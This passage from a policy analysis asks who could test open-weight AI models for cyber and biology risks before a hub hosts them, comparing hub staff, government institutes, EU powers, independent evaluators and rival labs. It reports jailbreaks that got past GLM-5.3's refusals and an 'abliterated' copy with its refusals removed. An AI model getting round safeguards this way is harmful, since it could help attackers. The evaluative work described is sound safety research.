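Leniency also carries risks for a hub, since scandals bring bad publicity and attention from regulators. This probably gives Hugging Face a good reason to remove sexual deepfakes, which journalists can find and show to be harmful. The incentive is weaker for cyber and biological risks. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to break into a company, investigators may never learn which model it was or where it came from.

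Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face creates another conflict of interest. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia publishes open models, including the Nemotron family, so staff at a hub it owned would be judging their parent company's products and those of its competitors. They could be too lenient with an Nvidia model or too strict with a rival's, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from an honest mistake. Nvidia also benefits from a plentiful supply of open models, including other developers', because many people run them on its chips.

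There is no public evidence that Nvidia has influenced a decision about a model. Hugging Face was moderating inconsistently long before the purchase. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that during Joe Biden's presidency, the company removed models that imitated Xi singing but left up similar models of Biden. A co-founder made at least one of the removals himself, so commercial and political judgments could affect moderation even when the hub was independent.

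Nvidia could easily pay for the specialists and computers that a better check would need, but that wouldn't make the hub's staff independent. The hub could reduce the conflict of interest by sending Nvidia's models, and those of its close competitors, to an outside judge, and by publishing its reasons for each refusal. It would also need to let refused developers appeal to someone who doesn't work for Nvidia.

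### What hub staff could do competently

Hub staff could do much of the work before and after the dangerous tests. They could separate new original models from derivatives, look for malicious code, and check that the hub publishes the same files a judge tested. For that last check, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures in guidance for companies that run open-weight models, according to Help Net Security. Staff could also send back a developer's report that leaves out cyber or biology, and refuse models whose pages openly offer them for attacks.

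With a few more engineers, the hub's staff could run public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, with the model's refusals removed. If a new model did much worse than open-weight models already in circulation, using a set-up that reproduced those models' expected scores, the staff could reasonably let the hub host it. If it did about as well or better, they should pass it to someone with the skills to test it properly. Malicious fine-tuning, cyber ranges and expert biology reviews would be beyond a team like the present one.

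Hub staff may be the only realistic judge of most derivatives, because nobody else will look at thousands of small changes. Staff could apply the verdict on the original model to a compressed or uncensored copy, provided that the judge had tested the original with its refusals removed. If an uploader had trained a derivative on exploits or virology data, staff could hold it back and ask what the data contained. The uploader could lie, and staff would often be unable to tell without testing the model.

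## Government AI institutes

Hub staff could ask a government AI institute to test a model that they can't judge themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI have both published tests of open-weight models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, and UK AISI belongs to Britain's science and technology ministry. Neither is a regulator, so they can't make a developer hand over a model or make a hub refuse one.

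### Staff and budgets

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, employing 40 would use the whole budget and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI's larger budget is probably part of the reason it can build its own cyber ranges.

CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI dates from 2023, so it averaged fewer than two assessments a month, far below the rate at which notable open-weight models come out. It could keep up with a hub only if the hub sent it just the few models that might be more dangerous than anything already available.

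CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days in April 2026, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of the parent agency now fills in. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

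CAISI gets some of its expertise from a research partnership with the American company Scale AI. Together they developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 leading models got about half the questions right, and the best model got about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. A small institute can get a good test this way, but it relies on a company that also has AI developers as customers.

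### What a government can bring

The institutes' clearest advantage is access to closed models with some of their safeguards off. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the developers' filters around the three closed models were disabled. A tester using the public versions might have measured how well the filters worked instead of what the models could do. The institutes can therefore estimate fairly reliably how far an open-weight model is behind the best closed ones.

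For a hub this is mainly useful for planning, since a new model's marginal risk depends on what people can already download.

The access also depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had them since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before release, Tom's Hardware reported. The Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models are not among these five companies.

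A government institute can also consult other agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped UK AISI with its hardest cyber range, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan puts CAISI in charge of assessments related to national security. Staff with security clearances could compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons and the groups that want them. The two published assessments described below show no sign of such a comparison. They rely on benchmarks and a cyber range, which anyone with the models and the private tests could run again without a clearance. A hub has no way of knowing whether the institutes also reached classified conclusions.

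### GLM-5.2, tested after release

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as anyone could, and ran them on rented cloud servers under its own control. Its report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished or revised the report on or after that day.

The main cyber results were as follows. ExploitBench measures progress towards a working browser exploit, and the capture-the-flag score is the share of puzzles solved.

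| Model | ExploitBench milestones | Capture-the-flag puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | No score | 32%, estimated from some of the puzzles |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41% | 71% |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57% | 66% |

CAISI combines results like these into a single score with a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

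*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points for overall capability and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

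On the equivalent scale for cyber, GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, which puts it about four months behind. The method lets CAISI compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. But a single score can hide the fact that a model is mediocre at most hacking tasks and excellent at one dangerous kind, which a hub would want to know.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, made first directly and then with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it attempted all ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to test for refusals. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models tested and fewer than the other Chinese ones.

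The biology test measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether it was right. CAISI measured detail by counting relevant keywords, so an answer with the right vocabulary and the wrong method could score well. Accuracy matters because bad advice may be one reason the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial got so little help from models. CAISI did give GLM-5.2 general science exams, and it scored 91% on one, but those exams don't measure the skills needed to make a pathogen.

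CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed. This probably made little difference to the ExploitBench score, since the model didn't refuse that kind of work. In biology the omission leaves a large gap, because users can easily remove the refusals and CAISI didn't check what information the model could give without them. CAISI acknowledges that its safeguard results show only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts.

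The report doesn't describe any malicious fine-tuning either, or show whether the cyber scores were still rising when the model ran out of tokens. It carefully measures the released model's hacking ability, but as a pre-hosting check it would have covered almost nothing in biology and provided little information about later derivatives.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capability on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

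| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. It finished The Last Ones range in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already finished it, so the institutes concluded that the ability to solve the range was no longer limited to a few models.

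The institutes called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting limited their tests, so they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone and were less certain of it than of their estimates for other models. They didn't test biology.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench here and 21% in CAISI's own report. The difference is unexplained, but the two teams may have used slightly different set-ups. It is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so a hub shouldn't give much weight to a gap of two or three points between scores from different reports.

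The tests probably understate what a determined misuser could get from Kimi K3. The institutes don't report fine-tuning it, and they couldn't have done so freely without the weights. They also stopped each attempt on the range at the usual token limit, where some models are still improving. Refusals didn't lower the scores. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much better the model would have done with more effort.

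Testing a model through an online service also doesn't show whether the hub will receive the same model. The institutes had no files to fingerprint, so they couldn't confirm that the weights Moonshot later published were those of the model they had tested. To check, someone would have had to repeat at least one test on the published files.

### Could a bad result have stopped hosting?

CAISI got GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, so a bad result would have come too late for the hub to refuse to host the model. Hugging Face could have removed it, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

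Kimi K3 is the more interesting case because the institutes published their findings before Moonshot released the weights. If they had found that it matched Mythos Preview, neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights or Hugging Face from hosting them. Their report made no recommendations to hubs and set no threshold above which a hub should refuse a model. Hugging Face would have had four days to decide whether to host it. Its terms would have let it decline, and a joint warning from two governments would have given it a strong reason to. But Moonshot could still have put the weights on its own website or on a Chinese hub.

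A bad result might also have led the US government to act in other ways. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that some officials had considered restricting open-weight models. In the same month, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced chips and copying capabilities from American models. So some officials were open to acting against the company, but restrictions would have taken longer than four days and wouldn't have bound people outside the United States.

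If the largest hub had refused to host the model, it would at least have been less convenient to get, and defenders might have had a little more time to fix the flaws it could exploit. Refusing seems worthwhile for a very dangerous model, but the hub would have to trust the institutes enough to turn away one of the year's most popular releases.

### US policy on open-weight models

The American government has changed its mind about whether to test open-weight models before release, and it has done most of this in private.

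When the five developers agreed to CAISI's terms in May 2026, the White House was reportedly considering mandatory reviews. President Trump's 2 June executive order kept the reviews voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as cybersecurity assessments, so the programme doesn't seem to cover biology. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

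The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests. It didn't publish the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The next day, officials told leading AI companies that open-weight models would be left out of the tests. The Straits Times' sources said this applied to Chinese models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that American open models were also exempt, and that the tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) added that the exclusion was "at least for now".

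Officials said they wanted both open and closed models to succeed. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also objected to restrictions, saying that open-weight models help AI develop and make it more secure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

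The programme excluded open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most because developers can't recall the weights if a later test goes badly. There is still a reasonable case for starting with closed models, because they tend to reach dangerous capabilities first. A voluntary American programme also couldn't oblige Moonshot or Z.ai to take part.

By 13 August the administration was reportedly preparing to reverse the decision. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), relaying a report in WIRED, said that the tests could include open models once they reached frontier-level capability. If that means matching the best closed models, the rule might not cover any open-weight models while they remain several months behind. Under that definition, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would not have been tested, although each was the most cyber-capable open-weight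 model assessed up to that point. A hub would instead need a rule based on whether a new model is more dangerous than what people can already download.

The framework was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say which models had been tested, though OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for publication. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the rules, so the developers who might later have to follow the rules knew least about them.

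On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

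Huang signed for Nvidia, which had confirmed that month that it was buying Hugging Face. The commitments concern models that a company trains and deploys, so they don't appear to require Nvidia to check what other people upload to a hub it owns.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed another arrangement, a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves. It would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews, and The Straits Times reported that it was unclear how the body would relate to the testing programme. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff and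 is meant to keep America ahead in AI.

Congress has been more concerned about dependence on China. In November 2026, House Republicans on two committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) says the report recommends building up American alternatives, tightening chip controls and acting against the copying of American models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, 60% of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Many American businesses would therefore have reason to complain if a hub refused the next strong Chinese model.

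As of late November 2026, the White House doesn't appear to have confirmed the reported reversal or published the framework. A hub can't assume any US agency will test a new open-weight model before its release.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission has more legal authority than either institute. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't show whether the model complies with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

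The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless their models pose a systemic risk.

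The Commission's powers don't amount to a pre-hosting check. Developers don't need its approval before they publish weights, and by the time an evaluation starts, a recall may be pointless. The duties fall on the developer, not the hub, and the Commission doesn't have to evaluate a model when a hub asks. A fine would worry a company with European customers more than one that only posts weights online.

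The power could still help a hub indirectly. A developer that expects the Commission to ask questions later has a reason to test properly before release and keep good records, which the hub could ask to see. If the Commission published its findings on one model, a hub could use them when judging later models.

### Political direction

Government institutes have no product to sell, but they work for politicians who have views about AI companies and about China. In November 2026, AP cited two anonymous former officials in reporting that officials at the renamed CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

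Political pressure could push a verdict on a Chinese model in either direction. An administration that wants to show America is ahead would welcome low capability scores, which would make the model look safer to host than it is. One that wants American companies to stop using Chinese models would welcome alarming results.

CAISI's published work gives some reassurance that it judges models fairly. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. An American government might have wanted that result, but CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to make sure that it was running the model properly. Anyone can check CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by running ExploitBench on the public weights.

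Political priorities are easier to see in what an institute chooses to test. In its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI measured how often the answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. This may matter to a government, but a hub can't use it to judge whether someone could attack a network with the model. The assessment didn't cover biology.

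A Chinese developer might reasonably refuse to send unreleased weights to an American agency directed by the White House. It might trust UK AISI a little more, but Britain is a close American ally and shares test results with the United States. If a hub required an American verdict before hosting a model, those developers could move to a hub that didn't.

### Secrecy

CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to AP, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The lack of published research already affects hubs. GLM-5.3, released after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, could build complete exploits, but the published evidence of this came from Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai. UK AISI has continued to publish, including its results for GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range.

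Some secrecy is sensible, but a hub could act on a short public statement that listed the model's scores and the models it was compared with, and said whether the testers had removed its refusals and fine-tuned it. The Kimi K3 assessment came close to this in a few pages without revealing anything an attacker could use. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told AP that these decisions should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

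### What a hub could ask of an institute

The institutes choose which models to test and when, and neither has to respond to a hub's request. A hub that waited for their reports would have had one in time for Kimi K3 but none for GLM-5.2.

A written agreement could fix part of this. CAISI already has agreements with developers, and nothing obvious prevents it or UK AISI from making one with a hub. The hub would hold back any model that looked stronger than the open-weight models it already hosts and, with the developer's permission, send the institute the exact files. The institute would test the model on both cyber and biology with its refusals removed, and reply within a fixed number of days. It could give the hub a verdict and a few scores without sharing the dangerous details.

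UK AISI looks like the better partner for now, since it has more money, still publishes and has been through less upheaval. The hub could ask both institutes about a model that would clearly change what people can download, since each could catch some of the other's mistakes. It would also have to decide in advance what to do if neither replied in time, because an institute would probably put urgent requests from its own government first.

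## Independent evaluators and rival laboratories

An independent evaluator doesn't answer to a government, so a hub could contract one to test a model by an agreed date. Several non-profits and security companies already do this kind of testing. Rival AI developers also test each other's models and usually have more money and computing power than independent evaluators, but they benefit when a competitor's model looks dangerous.

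### Who the evaluators are

Most evaluators specialise, and a hub would usually need one for cyber and another for biology.

| Evaluator | Type | Work relevant to a hub |
|---|---|---|
| METR | American non-profit | Reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study; helped run the largest laboratory trial |
| SecureBio | American non-profit | Develops tests of virology and DNA design |
| RAND | American research organisation | Compared 39 models on biology benchmarks; works with METR on testing before release |
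| SaferAI | French non-profit | Rates developers' risk management; tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology |
| Irregular | Commercial company | Runs multi-stage attack scenarios on open and closed models |

Independent evaluators seem to be small, though good figures are hard to find. Apollo Research, which also tests closed models, lists more than a dozen people on its *Team* page, including a chief information security officer, a post that any evaluator holding unreleased weights would need to fill. SaferAI came to testing from a different background. An older recruitment notice described its work mainly as risk management, company ratings and policy. An older assessment on Manifund, a charitable funding site, said that many of SaferAI's staff were junior and that the more experienced ones mostly came from neighbouring fields such as aviation standards. The team may have changed considerably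 since.

Commercial testers can work fast. Nine days after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported evaluations by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. Both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models on benchmarks of security investigation and finding flaws.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported weaker results. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, although it often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. It also solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which sets open-ended research goals. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because finding a flaw and carrying an attack through to the end are different skills. But a hub that had seen only the first two evaluations could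 have greatly overestimated how close the model was to running attacks on its own.

Irregular later tested the successor, GLM-5.3, on 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios. The model completed three at least once. Help Net Security reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released about eight months earlier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different test. An evaluator that keeps testing new models in the same way is especially useful to a hub because it already has the comparison scores needed to judge marginal risk.

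Some open-weight developers already use outside testers. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, had the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus test the model's ability to carry out attacks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) summarises the outcome in one sentence, saying that the security team thought none of the findings increased risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly cites a "third-party assurance evaluation" to support its conclusion that the model contains no more knowledge of dangerous chemistry than other open-weight models. Since both developers are describing someone else's verdict, a hub should ask to see the evaluator's own report.

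### Three levels of access

An evaluator's access limits what it can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
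| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: inspect all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even black-box access can be fairly informative if the developer supplies a version without refusals and switches off its filters. But an evaluator with only black-box access can't do its own malicious fine-tuning. A hub would decide whether to publish a model based directly on the pre-hosting check, so under this scheme the evaluator should normally have AL3.

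Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware has the white-box access that AL3 includes, without having to ask. AL3 also covers information about the model, but the download doesn't include the developer's internal test results and often leaves out the training data. Without that information, an evaluator may struggle to tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

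Evaluators do not automatically get access to a model before its release. The developer has to grant it, or the hub could if it already holds the files in a private repository and the developer agrees. A hub could make that agreement a condition of hosting.

According to Charnock and colleagues, developers have two main reasons to resist: evaluators might leak secrets, and supervising them takes up staff time. Leaks are less of a concern for open-weight models, since the developer is about to publish the weights anyway. But the developer may still want to keep its training methods secret, and a leak of the weights before the verdict would make the verdict pointless. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run deeper tests through a controlled interface, without holding the weights. This would reduce the risk of a leak but leave evaluators dependent on whoever operates the interface.

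Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days of access. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic.

Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is enough time to run existing tests but probably not to build new ones. Z.ai also chose the partners and decided whether to release the weights afterwards. A hub could ask for a similar delay, but choose the evaluator itself and get access to the results.

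The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to an existing rule on access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, developers that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give those evaluators adequate access. The Code doesn't say exactly what "adequate" means, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their levels to help define it.

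The Code makes exceptions for models already shown to be comparably safe and for developers that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. With so few evaluators available, developers might use the second exception often. The Code puts these duties on developers that sign it, wherever they are based, and not on hubs.

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology through Z.ai's online service. The Next Web, citing a TechCrunch report, says SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

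Other testers reached broadly similar conclusions about its capability. CAISI matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Irregular placed its hacking skills near those of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but found it less reliable. CAISI and UK AISI had also matched it to Opus 4.6. This agreement between testers with different methods is more useful to a hub than any single score.

The results on refusals are harder to reconcile. SaferAI saw no refusals, whereas CAISI saw the model refuse most of the openly malicious cyber requests but none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers.

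The difference in access probably doesn't explain why SaferAI saw fewer refusals than CAISI. A developer's service normally refuses at least as much as the weights behind it, because the developer can add filters to the model's trained refusals. If the service had made the difference, SaferAI should have seen more refusals. Z.ai could have been running a different version or giving the model different standing instructions, but there is a simpler explanation.

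SaferAI's tasks presumably looked like technical work, as CAISI's exploit tasks did, and neither tester saw a refusal on such tasks. CAISI's biology results fit the same pattern, since the model answered many of the sensitive questions but not all of them.

Tests of GLM-5.3 give some support to this explanation. Anthropic found that the released version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Irregular gave the same model 13 attack scenarios and saw no refusals. The kind of task is again the most likely reason for the difference.

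Sending the same prompts to the service and to the downloaded weights would settle the question for GLM-5.2. Without such a test, the evidence for the explanation is good but indirect. CAISI's ten exploit tasks are also a small sample. A model that refused 30% of such tasks would still have about a 3% chance of refusing none of the ten.

Evaluators also influence refusal rates by deciding which prompts count as harmful. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the evaluator FAR.AI checked two sets of prompts by asking four closed models whether each one was harmful. The models classified or blocked the prompts as harmful in all but one of 1,440 cases. This is a sensible way to confirm that a model should refuse a prompt, but it would probably exclude many of the ambiguous technical tasks on which GLM-5.2 was so cooperative. A model could therefore do very well on prompts like FAR.AI's and still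 help with an exploit.

The disagreement over refusals mainly affects how a hub reads published reports, which should include examples of the prompts. It matters less for a pre-hosting check, because the judge should remove the refusals anyway.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of GLM-5.3, which its competitor Z.ai had released the month before. The study was one of the most detailed examinations of an open-weight model that year.

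Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, on a private benchmark, and in sessions where its researchers worked with the model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. On the private benchmark, which measured how often a model could take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two other open-weight models, scored zero. According to Kumari, so did GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

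These numbers don't show whether GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview is more capable. Mythos Preview leads by about 1.5 percentage points on ExploitBench. If all the attempts were independent, a 95% interval for the true gap would run from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because 410 attempts would be ten on each of the benchmark's 41 flaws, and a model that solves a flaw once is likely to solve it again.

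Four successes in 100 tasks is also a small number. If GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally good and only four tasks separated them, GLM-5.3 would come out ahead on all four by chance about 6% of the time. Luck is a less convincing explanation, though, because three other models scored zero too.

In one session with researchers, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. GLM-5.3-Flash combined the flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

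These demonstrations show that the model can help with serious attacks. They don't measure uplift, because Anthropic's researchers were presumably experts already and nobody reports how similar researchers did without the model. The second test also used published flaws, so it is better evidence of the danger to people who are slow to install updates than of the danger to everyone else.

Anthropic also tested the safeguards and found that two simple techniques got around the released model's refusals 64% and 92% of the time. It then made an abliterated version, modified to remove the refusals, which still did most normal tasks. Tom's Hardware reports a refusal rate of 6% for this version and 14% for the Flash model, so the refusals gave little protection.

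### A competitor as judge

Anthropic has several reasons to want GLM-5.3 to look dangerous. It sells closed models, and customers can run an open-weight model without paying Anthropic. It was considering a stock market listing when it published the study, and it supports regulation that could restrict its rivals. Tom's Hardware also points out that abliterated models were already common on Hugging Face, which makes part of the finding less surprising, and that running one as large as GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power.

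The results weren't entirely convenient for Anthropic, since they suggest that people could download a model almost as good at writing exploits as one Anthropic had restricted for fear of misuse. But the same results could also help a company that wants tighter rules on open weights.

Others can check much of Anthropic's study, so a hub doesn't have to guess at the company's motives. GLM-5.3's weights and ExploitBench are both public, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the GLM-5.3 half of the main comparison. Outsiders can't repeat the private benchmark or the sessions with researchers, and only Anthropic and the testers it admits can run Mythos Preview.

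CAISI reported in late September that GLM-5.3 could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos Preview's, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, The Straits Times reports. But in Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 was far behind GPT-6 Astra on long attacks. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's conclusion is right about exploit writing, but that a hub shouldn't extend it to complete attacks.

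Selective publication is harder to detect than a wrong number. A company could test many rival models and publish only the most alarming results, all of them accurate. It could also study competitors' models more aggressively than its own. A hub could reduce this problem by asking the company to name the models and tests in advance and report every result, but the company would have little reason to agree.

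A rival would also be a poor choice to run the check before release, and few developers would agree to it. Charnock and colleagues warn that even an ordinary evaluator may carry knowledge between the companies it works for. Z.ai would be giving its unreleased model directly to a competitor, which could learn from it, prepare a response, or delay the release by testing slowly.

Rival laboratories can still help by publishing scores for comparison. Anthropic can run Mythos Preview with its safeguards off and publish its score on a public benchmark. An independent evaluator can then run the same benchmark on a new open-weight model. Anthropic would supply part of the evidence without judging another developer's model.

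### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

Formal independence from the developer doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can work freely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs.

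Researchers examined 12 African AI evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models, and the scoring used other institutes' tools. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented runs in any of the three exercises, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which countries have documented runs. The African projects that had design authority but not full infrastructure authority were at most partially independent.

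Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Their sample is also small, and most of the projects concerned languages or health, not dangerous capabilities. The distinction is still useful for comparing tests of open-weight models.

| Test | Who chose the tests | Who controlled access to the model |
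|---|---|---|
| METR's review of gpt-oss | OpenAI, with advice from METR | OpenAI |
| CAISI and UK AISI on Kimi K3 | The institutes | Moonshot |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Z.ai |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | CAISI | CAISI |
| Anthropic on GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Anthropic, at least for the versions it altered |

In the last two cases, the tester controlled both, and the developer had already released the weights. In the two cases before release, the developer controlled access and the testers had to accept its limits. A pre-hosting check needs to be as independent as the later tests but happen before release, so the evaluator needs the files before the public gets them.

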